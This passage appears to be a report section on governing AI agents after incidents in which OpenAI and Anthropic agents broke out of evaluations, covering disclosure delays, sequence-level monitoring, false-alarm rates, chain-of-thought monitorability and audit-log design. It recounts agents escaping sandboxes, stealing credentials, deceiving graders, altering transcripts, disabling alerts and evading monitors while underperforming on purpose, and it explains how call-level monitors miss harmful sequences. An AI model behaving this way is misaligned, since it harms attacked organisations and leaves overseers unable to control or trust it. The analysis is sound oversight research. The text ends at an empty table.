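OpenAI found the breach only during a retrospective review of agent activity. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing the agency's address for cyber security tips from the public. The email sat unnoticed for nearly 36 hours, and the news took another eight days to reach all the senior offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September without the government receiving formal notice. Altman later acknowledged "problems with protocols", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

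Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* covers a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but had learned that it was better to inform them with partial information. An earlier warning, even an incomplete one, would have let the portal's operator start looking for the flaw sooner, though wanting certainty first is reasonable in an investigation. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Anthropic had contacted the organisations in its July incidents within three days of identifying them, though it had trouble reaching one.

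Australia's government also commissioned a rapid review and, in November, accepted all 18 of its recommendations. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that these include a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting of harms by a deadline the government has not yet set. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that developers currently decide for themselves whether to report. Both companies said they would welcome a reporting duty.

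The review also proposed an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Such a law would make the company answerable even if each of its teams could blame another. It might also discourage companies from admitting what their agents had done, so the review recommended some protection from penalties for those that report promptly. The Australian Federal Police had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

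A reporting deadline would address only part of the delay. A three-day limit, counted from when a company discovers a breach, would have cut at least 26 of the 29 days that OpenAI waited. It would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, or an email that nobody at the agency had opened.

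## Monitoring single calls instead of whole sequences

Staff can pause a harmful run only if something alerts them to it. Many monitors check each tool call separately. This call-level monitoring can miss a harmful run in which every call looks acceptable on its own. Sequence-level monitoring evaluates the whole run of actions and what it is leading to.

### Three permitted calls

A call-level monitor is a function *m* that takes a single call *c*, including its parameters, and returns a decision:

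*m*(*c*) ∈ {allow, block}.

A monitor that checks each call in isolation could be a list of forbidden commands or a highly accurate second model. Either way, its decision cannot depend on what the agent did earlier.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes three calls:

1. It reads the customer list.
2. It writes a file to a folder called Deliveries.
3. It shares that folder with a supplier.

If the file is a copy of the list, the supplier can now see the names and telephone numbers of 8,000 customers. Nobody authorised this, but the agent also makes each of the three calls in its ordinary work. To stop the disclosure, a call-level monitor would have to block at least one of these calls.

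| Call the monitor blocks | Legitimate work it would also stop |
|---|---|
| Read the customer list | Finding duplicate entries |
| Write a copy of the list to the folder | Saving a backup before a merge |
| Share the folder with the supplier | Letting the supplier see delivery dates |

Examining each call more closely does not help. The second call shows that the file contains customer data but not who will later be able to open the folder. The third specifies a folder and a recipient but not the folder's contents.

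The monitor could check the folder's contents before allowing the third call. This is sensible, but the decision would then depend on what earlier calls left there as well as on the call itself. The check would also miss an agent that shared the empty folder first and added the list afterwards.

A monitor with a small memory can catch both versions. It keeps one list of folders where the agent has put customer data and another of folders that outsiders can open, and it blocks any call that would put the same folder on both lists. The agent can still save backups and share delivery dates in separate folders.

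The wholesaler could instead reserve one folder for customer data and forbid sharing it. Two rules that each check a single call would then be enough, because the IT staff would have changed the agent's job to suit the monitor. They cannot do this for every harmful combination, because an agent with 40 tools can make 40 kinds of call but 64,000 different sequences of three calls.

### What a monitor can enforce

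In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. Such a policy must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. A run that breaks the policy must remain in violation whatever the program does later, and the violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, meaning they rule out some specified bad event.

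One of Schneider's examples closely resembles the wholesaler's problem. The policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. An automaton, a simple machine that moves between states, can enforce it with two states:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

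A call-level monitor is an automaton with only one state, so the calls it has already seen cannot affect its next decision. Access rules that depend on a program's history are enforceable, as Basin and colleagues (2012) note in their summary of Schneider's result.

The two-state rule is too restrictive for the wholesaler because it would stop an agent that reads the customer list to find duplicates and then shares an unrelated delivery schedule. The sales manager cares whether information from the list ended up in the shared file. Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that policy, because whether information has flowed from the list to the file depends partly on what the file would have contained if the list had been different, and the monitor observes only the current run. For example, a delivery schedule that puts the biggest spenders first reveals something about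 them even if it contains no spending figures.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as treating every file the agent writes after reading the list as customer data. This prevents the disclosure but also blocks some legitimate runs.

Schneider's approach also assumes that the monitor has enough memory, can stop the program, receives every relevant step and is isolated from the program. He did not expect memory to be a problem in practice. Making sure the monitor receives every relevant step is harder, because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system. For an agent, "sharing" would have to include emails, uploads, edits to public wikis and the name lookups that OpenAI's agent used in September.

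Isolation can fail when an agent misunderstands an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications.

### When no single agent makes all the calls

Suppose the wholesaler uses one agent for customer records and another for suppliers. The first reads the customer list and saves a backup in Deliveries. An hour later, the second shares Deliveries with a supplier who needs to check tomorrow's dates, which also exposes the customer list. The first agent's sequence is a read followed by a write, and the second's is a single share. Each sequence is legitimate by itself, so a monitor that checks each agent separately cannot block either one without stopping ordinary work, even if it has that agent's full history.

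The IT staff could merge the two histories and monitor them as one sequence. This takes a lot of resources when there are hundreds of agents, most of whose actions are unrelated. Schneider suggests giving each machine in a distributed system its own automaton, which reduces communication and means that enforcing a machine's policy requires trusting only that machine. This approach works if all the events that make up a violation pass through one place.

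In this case they do, because both the write and the share go through the file service. A monitor there can keep the two lists of folders without tracking how many agents are involved. It still needs a way to identify that the backup contains customer data, so the database would have to label the data it releases and the first agent's software would have to preserve the label. A model that paraphrases the data could easily drop the label.

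The Hugging Face intrusion included a real case of this kind. According to OpenAI, one agent posted a credential for Hugging Face's production systems on the message board, and an agent in a separate evaluation run later used it. A reviewer who read only the second run would have seen a working credential but not that it had been stolen.

Counting messages between agents would not have been enough either. In one of the training runs for the model that drove the intrusion, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

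### OpenAI's sequence-level monitor and its replay test

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model had defeated a scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. After this and other incidents, including the NanoGPT pull request, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built what it calls trajectory-level monitoring.

The monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user is well placed to judge what the task required, but may be impatient for the result.

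Single calls also do not reveal when an agent has lost track of an instruction during a long run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as runs grew longer, and it trained the new model to retain them better. An agent might follow "do not contact customers" for the first hundred calls and violate it after the thousandth. A monitor that receives only the later call cannot check it against the instruction.

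To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that it judged all the misses low severity.

The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and published no figures, so the number of tasks and the number of harmless actions that the monitor flagged are unknown. If the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The tasks also came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, so the test does not measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar ones. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat the same action, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly.

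The missed cases may also have been "low severity" partly by luck. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out. Ideally, a monitor should catch such attempts whether or not they succeed.

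OpenAI restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. This is useful evidence from real work, though OpenAI would be least likely to see the incidents its monitor missed. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### The cost of false alarms

False alerts interrupt staff, and because serious incidents are rare, they can far outnumber true ones. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs, of which 10 go out of scope. If the monitor detects 90% of the out-of-scope runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990, staff receive 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

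Let *π* be the share of runs that are out of scope, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are true is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*] = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the staff will spend about 168 hours on them, more than four working weeks for one person. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 acceptable runs.

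A less sensitive monitor creates less review work but misses more incidents. A second check on each flagged run is usually better. If the second check also keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, a person receives about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. As with two layers of network control, the gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first examine patterns in the model's internal activity. They flag readily, and a second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read transcripts from earlier in the run and reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further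 stage compares the transcript with network logs and other data before alerting a person.

OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers pass. Any one incident that the classifiers miss has only a one in 20 chance of being selected, but over time the sample helps OpenAI estimate how much the classifiers miss. OpenAI does not use the classifiers on its internal use of Codex or the training of its most advanced models.

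The investigating agent is best placed in the system to find a harmful sequence, but it examines only what the reviewing model has flagged. If no recent part of a long run looks suspicious, perhaps nobody will check how the parts fit together. The timing also differs from Schneider's model. For Codex and advanced training, the review happens at the end of a turn or when the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Such a review can limit a long intrusion, but it would probably detect the supplier's access to the customer list only after it had happened.

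False alarms still limit how OpenAI uses the system. OpenAI lets alerts wake staff at night only for training its most advanced models. For most other work, it pages people only during office hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex use. This is understandable given the numbers above, but an alert about an agent running overnight may go unread for many hours.

A monitor also cannot detect anything in a run it never receives. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports a finding by METR and Redwood Research that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If out-of-scope runs were equally common in reviewed and unreviewed traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of the out-of-scope runs it receives would catch 81% of them overall.

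Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of the traffic that included its cyber evaluation incidents. If it sampled by run, it had about a 1.2% chance of selecting at least one of the six runs behind its July disclosures. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare problems, though it can reveal common ones with little effort.

### What a model's reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this text may detect the purpose of a series of calls before the agent finishes it. If the wholesaler's agent wrote "the supplier will need the full customer list", the monitor could raise an alarm at the second call, even if nobody had written a rule about shared folders.

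OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often wrote their intentions plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The model that defeated the scanner in 2026 also wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI found that penalising such thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent.

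When a monitor flags a training run, OpenAI therefore does not lower the model's reward or remove the run from training. This keeps the monitor more informative, but OpenAI gives up a chance to correct the behaviour, and some flagged runs may earn a reward for a forbidden shortcut. The policy makes sense if hidden misbehaviour is more dangerous than visible misbehaviour and somebody acts on what the monitor finds.

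### Would the monitor have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI had no such monitor running on the cyber evaluations in July. In August, it claimed that its current system would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a replay of the recorded activity triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

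The claim is plausible because the agents spent days on the intrusion and, according to OpenAI, were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. Evidence from a live run also supports it. In the September incident, the monitor quickly flagged the activity, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

But an alert 30 hours before the breach would have come well into the wider sequence of events. OpenAI's timeline puts the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have come at 22:38 on 9 July. Agents had reached the internet almost two days before that and had first run code in the Modal customer's application 14 hours before. OpenAI probably counted the escape from the virtual machine on 9 July as the start. Unless the margin was much longer than 30 hours, the alert could have protected Hugging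 Face but would have come too late for the Modal customer.

No independent group has published a validation of the replay, and OpenAI has not released the system's detection rates. OpenAI built the current monitor after studying the intrusion, so the monitor was unusually likely to catch this case. The claim is also only that the monitor would have paged staff, which does not mean they would have stopped the run. On 27 June, staff received an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run and let that run continue.

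### Astra's less informative reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives another reason to doubt whether this monitor can be relied on for newer models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks.

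OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These qualifications are fair, but monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the fall "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

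The July replay is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on Astra, because the agents in that incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. If detection fell from 90% to 60% in the earlier example, the staff would receive 6 true alerts instead of 9, still among about 1,000 false ones. The total would drop only from 1,009 to 1,006, so nobody watching the number of alerts would notice that the monitor now missed four incidents in ten.

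The same problem makes one of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and its other tests support that view. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor relied heavily on written reasoning, part of the drop could be due to poorer detection. Planting known violations in both models' runs would help separate the two effects.

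In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

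Competition may add to this. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

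OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and if one becomes harder to monitor, the other becomes more important. The wholesaler's two lists of folders would work just as well with a model that wrote no reasoning, but they would catch only the kind of disclosure that somebody had anticipated. To catch unanticipated harms, a monitor has to infer what the agent is doing from its actions, which is harder if the reasoning no longer explains them.

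## Records that cannot show what an agent did

An out-of-scope action that no monitor flagged may still be in the logs weeks later. To recognise it, an investigator needs to know both what the agent did and whether it had permission, but many logs record only one of these.

### A test for an adequate record

A run's history is everything that bears on whether the agent stayed within its mandate, including its instructions, any approvals, its actions and their order. The trace is the part of that history that the record preserves. A record is adequate if no permitted history leaves the same trace as a forbidden one. Writing *T*(*h*) for the trace of a history *h*, this means that

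*T*(*h*) ≠ *T*(*h*′)

whenever *h* is permitted and *h*′ is forbidden. If two such histories leave identical traces, even a perfect investigator has to guess between them.

Suppose the wholesaler has a second agent, which erases customers' records when they ask the company to delete their data. It shares a database credential with the agent that merges duplicates. The database logs that the shared account deleted customer 2,310's record at 14:02. The erasure agent may have carried out that customer's request, or the merging agent may have deleted an inactive customer's record as clutter. Both would leave the same line in the log, so the log cannot show which one happened.

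Separate credentials would resolve this case, but the same line could still hide others. Each field below separates a different pair of histories.

| Field | Permitted history | Forbidden history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run identity | The erasure agent deleted the customer. | The merging agent did. |
| Instruction in force | The agent deleted an inactive customer while its instructions allowed this. | It did so after the sales manager had ruled it out. |
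| Approval relied on | The manager approved this deletion. | The agent reused her approval of another one. |
| Inputs seen | The two entries had the same tax number. | They had different tax numbers, so the agent should have asked. |
| Result | The agent saved the order history, then deleted the entry. | The save failed, and the agent deleted the entry anyway. |
| Link to the preceding action | The deletion completed a merge of that customer's entries. | The agent was merging another customer's entries. |

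The record needs a separate identifier for each run because one agent may be working on several jobs at once, including one that a manager has cancelled. It also needs the agent's inputs, which are easy to overlook. Without them, nobody can check whether an entry the agent deleted was a duplicate.

Who fills in each field also matters. A merging agent can misread the approval it relied on and record it incorrectly, so the approval system should fill in that field.

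### Why a log of events may not show authorisation

Published accounts of the Kiro outage disagree on whether the agent's change required a second person's approval. An investigator could not settle this from a log of the deletion and would need the approval rule that applied at the time.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that this gap is built into ordinary systems. Access controls determine who may act, and logs record the effects afterwards, but neither records the decision to allow a particular action. The problem gets worse when the rules change. If the wholesaler's IT staff tighten the deletion policy in June, someone investigating in July may judge a May deletion by the June policy.

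Fatmi's system decides on each action before it runs and records the time, the outcome, the policy version, and hashes of the action and the system's state. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. An investigator can rerun the decision with the same action, policy and state and should get the same answer. A different policy can change the answer. In Fatmi's example, an email held for approval under one policy is refused under a stricter one.

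Each record also includes the fingerprint of the record before it. Anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain from that point on. The chain gives less protection against an agent that controls the whole log, which could recompute every later fingerprint or remove the most recent records. To prevent this, the operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent cannot change.

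The system took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on one workstation, or about seven seconds over 3,000 calls. Fatmi works for Faramesh Labs, which develops the system, and no independent group has confirmed the paper's results. Fatmi reports that about seven in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid authorisation in normal operation, and attributes these to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test.

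Fatmi also deliberately excludes whether a policy expresses what its owner intended. The wholesaler could therefore prove that version 12 of its policy allowed the deletion of customer 2,310 without learning whether the manager wanted it. A fingerprint can only confirm that a copy somebody kept is genuine, so it cannot restore a deleted entry.

### Five kinds of record failure

Records can fall short in several ways, and each needs a different repair.

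| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing events | The log server is full for an hour while the agent keeps deleting entries. | Number the log entries so that gaps are visible, and stop the agent if logging stops. |
| Uncertain attribution | Two agents share a credential. | Give each run its own identity. |
| Broken order | The database clock is four minutes fast, so a deletion made two minutes before its approval appears to come two minutes after it. | Link each action to the one before it. |
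| Lost context | The log says "approved" but does not include the request that the manager saw. | Save the request as it appeared on her screen. |
| Records the agent can alter | The agent can write to the folder that holds its logs. | Send log entries to storage that the agent cannot change. |

A tamper-proof log can still contain ambiguous entries, and a detailed log is of little use as evidence if the agent can rewrite it. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion encountered all five failures.

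### Hugging Face's forensic timeline

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, began with its own half of the evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes using AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The agents reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

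At that point, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model was involved or who was running it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. Hugging Face recovered them from logs that the agents had left in an outside code sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions the company could recover.

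Matching credentials linked this breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. The credentials came from files in an account that the agents had used as a staging area on an outside storage service. OpenAI says Hugging Face had also found that account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation.

A matching credential is good evidence of a connection because two people are very unlikely to produce the same long random string by chance. It is weaker evidence if the credential was already public, since unrelated attackers could both have copied it. The address and the storage account made coincidence much less plausible. Each company held part of the evidence, but neither had established the connection from its own records.

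Hugging Face's records were better at showing what the agents did than why. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, but investigators who could read the agents' reasoning reached a different conclusion.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that each task asked for. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the text. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account of the motive is more convincing than Hugging Face's because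 agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed that the review would address seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The questions did not cover the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The review therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of how staff handled the warnings in May and June.

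The reviewers received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, OpenAI chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found by searching for any use of the board. The broader search was better because searching for known signs of an attack tends to find agents that resemble those already caught.

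Even this unusually large body of evidence had gaps:

- **Missing events.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.
- **Uncertain attribution.** Agents chose their own names. The reviewers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.
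- **Broken order.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Lost context.** Messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a great deal of surrounding text.
- **Altered records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that did not match what had actually run.

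The false tool calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but it acknowledges that successful tampering might leave no evidence. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

These statements are hard to reconcile. METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received, and it guesses that any scoring model OpenAI may have used would have read the same kind of transcripts. OpenAI may have another log that the agents did not affect, or it may not have counted small tests. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the difference. OpenAI could resolve it by comparing the 96 transcripts with a log from outside the agents' machines.

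The message board is also uncertain evidence, because OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrative control of a cluster that ran the package service. By then, the agents could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, since they had little reason to and METR saw no earlier attempt succeed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July.

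The reviewers had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it sometimes misled the reviewers on purpose.

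In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given it an innocent description. The agent analysing the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code. A record containing only the word "approved" could lead to the same mistake, so the approval field has to identify the approver.

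METR also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The reviewers could read its reasoning but could not test whether it behaved differently under different instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

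OpenAI paid METR nothing for the review, but it could remove non-public information and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR reports that the instructions told the agents to use only one specified vulnerability, and outsiders must rely on that description to judge which actions were out of scope.

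### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic began searching its old cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with no alert or complaint to start from. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest dating from April. According to Anthropic, the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

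The affected organisations' own logs may not have revealed the intrusions. Claude got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and a login with a guessed password can leave the same trace as a login by the account's owner. The transcripts contained the evidence that distinguished the two, but only Anthropic and its evaluation partner could search them.

The search also missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the company had already been wrong about which test environments were sealed. Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts to save time, and that this left the runs out. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missed runs included the January incident, which was by then about seven months old.

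Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cyber evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an initial pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read those, so Anthropic again used its models for the review. Anthropic had found all four incidents before this wider scan began, although that headline and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* suggest that the scan uncovered them.

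A search of this kind can fail even when it covers every run. When Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, parts of the transcript would have looked like an ordinary exercise to anyone who did not know the company existed. A transcript also contains only what passed between the model and its tools, so it cannot show everything that happened on the 15 outside systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package.

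There is a way to estimate how much a search has missed, which biologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same runs separately. If they find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> incidents, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 12 incidents and the other finds 10, and eight of them are the same. The estimated total is 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is probably still missing. The method assumes the searches are independent. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to overlook the same subtle cases, and the estimate will be too low. Anthropic's four incidents are too few for a useful estimate, but a company could plant known violations among its transcripts to see how many its search finds.

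An outside review would also help. In July, Anthropic was discussing one that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the relevant models, which is more access than METR had at OpenAI. On 31 August, Anthropic said it planned to have METR review both Anthropic's own incidents and the one at the UK AI Security Institute. Preparations for the review had already led to the discovery of the January case.

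### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

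For most high-risk systems, the Act sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but not which fields they must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These logs come closer to an adequate record because they cover the inputs and the verification as well as the event.

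The Act will do little for most of the deployments described here. The wholesaler's merging agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market, which is when the most serious incidents happened. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since a company that deleted its January logs in July could not have found Anthropic's fourth incident in August.

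The Next Web points out that under European rules, a company must report a serious incident only once it knows about it. A company that keeps poor records, or never searches them, may therefore have less to report than one that looks carefully. A duty to keep logs would be more effective if companies also had to review at least some of them.

### Privacy and storage

Storing fuller records is seldom a serious problem when they are text, although people often object to the space they take up, as well as to the personal data they collect. If each of the 3,000 calls in the wholesaler's job involves 20 kilobytes of inputs and results, the records take up 60 megabytes. Saving a copy of an eight-megabyte customer table at every call would take 24 gigabytes, but the IT staff can instead save just the entries that each call touched. Reading the records costs more than storing them, as METR's bill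 suggests.

The privacy objection is stronger. If the erasure agent's log includes every entry it deletes, the wholesaler still holds the data of customers who asked it to forget them. An adequate record can contain less. To show that a deletion was permitted, the log needs the number of the customer's request and a match with the entry, but not the customer's address or order history. A fingerprint could provide the match, but staff would have to compute it with a secret key, because a computer could otherwise recover a telephone number from its fingerprint by trying every possible number.

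The wholesaler needs to keep the original entries that the merging agent combines, because without them nobody can tell a bad merge from a good one. It could delete them after 90 days, which would protect customers but prevent anyone from properly investigating a mistake discovered in the fourth month. The right period depends on how long mistakes usually take to surface, which the wholesaler will not know at first.

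Records can also contain secrets that help the next attacker. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrative access. A transcript that includes every input in full could expose passwords in the same way. Hugging Face analysed its logs on its own computers, and mentions as an advantage that none of the credentials in them left the company.

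Anthropic said in July that it would publish one lightly redacted transcript but withhold the rest for the time being to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's summaries. An independent reviewer who had access to the full transcripts, and agreed not to publish private details, could check the company's account while still protecting those organisations.

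## Classifying real incidents and testing the four classes

An investigator with a good record of an incident still has to decide what failed. Two people can read the same record and disagree, so it helps to follow a fixed procedure:

1. List the safeguards that should have kept the agent within its mandate or shown whether it stayed there. Mark each one as held, failed or absent.
2. Give every failed or absent safeguard a class, using the four questions about reach, checks, decisions and records.
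3. Note the evidence for each assignment, who supplied it and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

The list of safeguards needs a limit, because after an incident people can always imagine one more. A reasonable limit is to include only safeguards that the operator had in place, used elsewhere or added afterwards. Monitoring could belong to two classes, so here a monitor that could have stopped the run counts as procedural, and a log that only supports a later investigation counts as evidentiary.

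Suppose the wholesaler's merging agent deletes the record of customer 2,310, which had no duplicate. The agent's login let it delete any customer, a technical failure that the database's permission settings can prove. The sales manager approved the batch from a screen that showed only the number of changes, a procedural failure that a saved copy of the screen would confirm. Nobody had decided what to do about inactive customers, which is an organisational failure. The evidence for that is weaker, because all an investigator can show is that no instruction was found. Two agents shared the login, an evidentiary failure that is visible in the log.

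### Six incidents coded

The table applies the procedure to six of the incidents described earlier.

| Incident | Technical | Procedural | Organisational | Evidentiary | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
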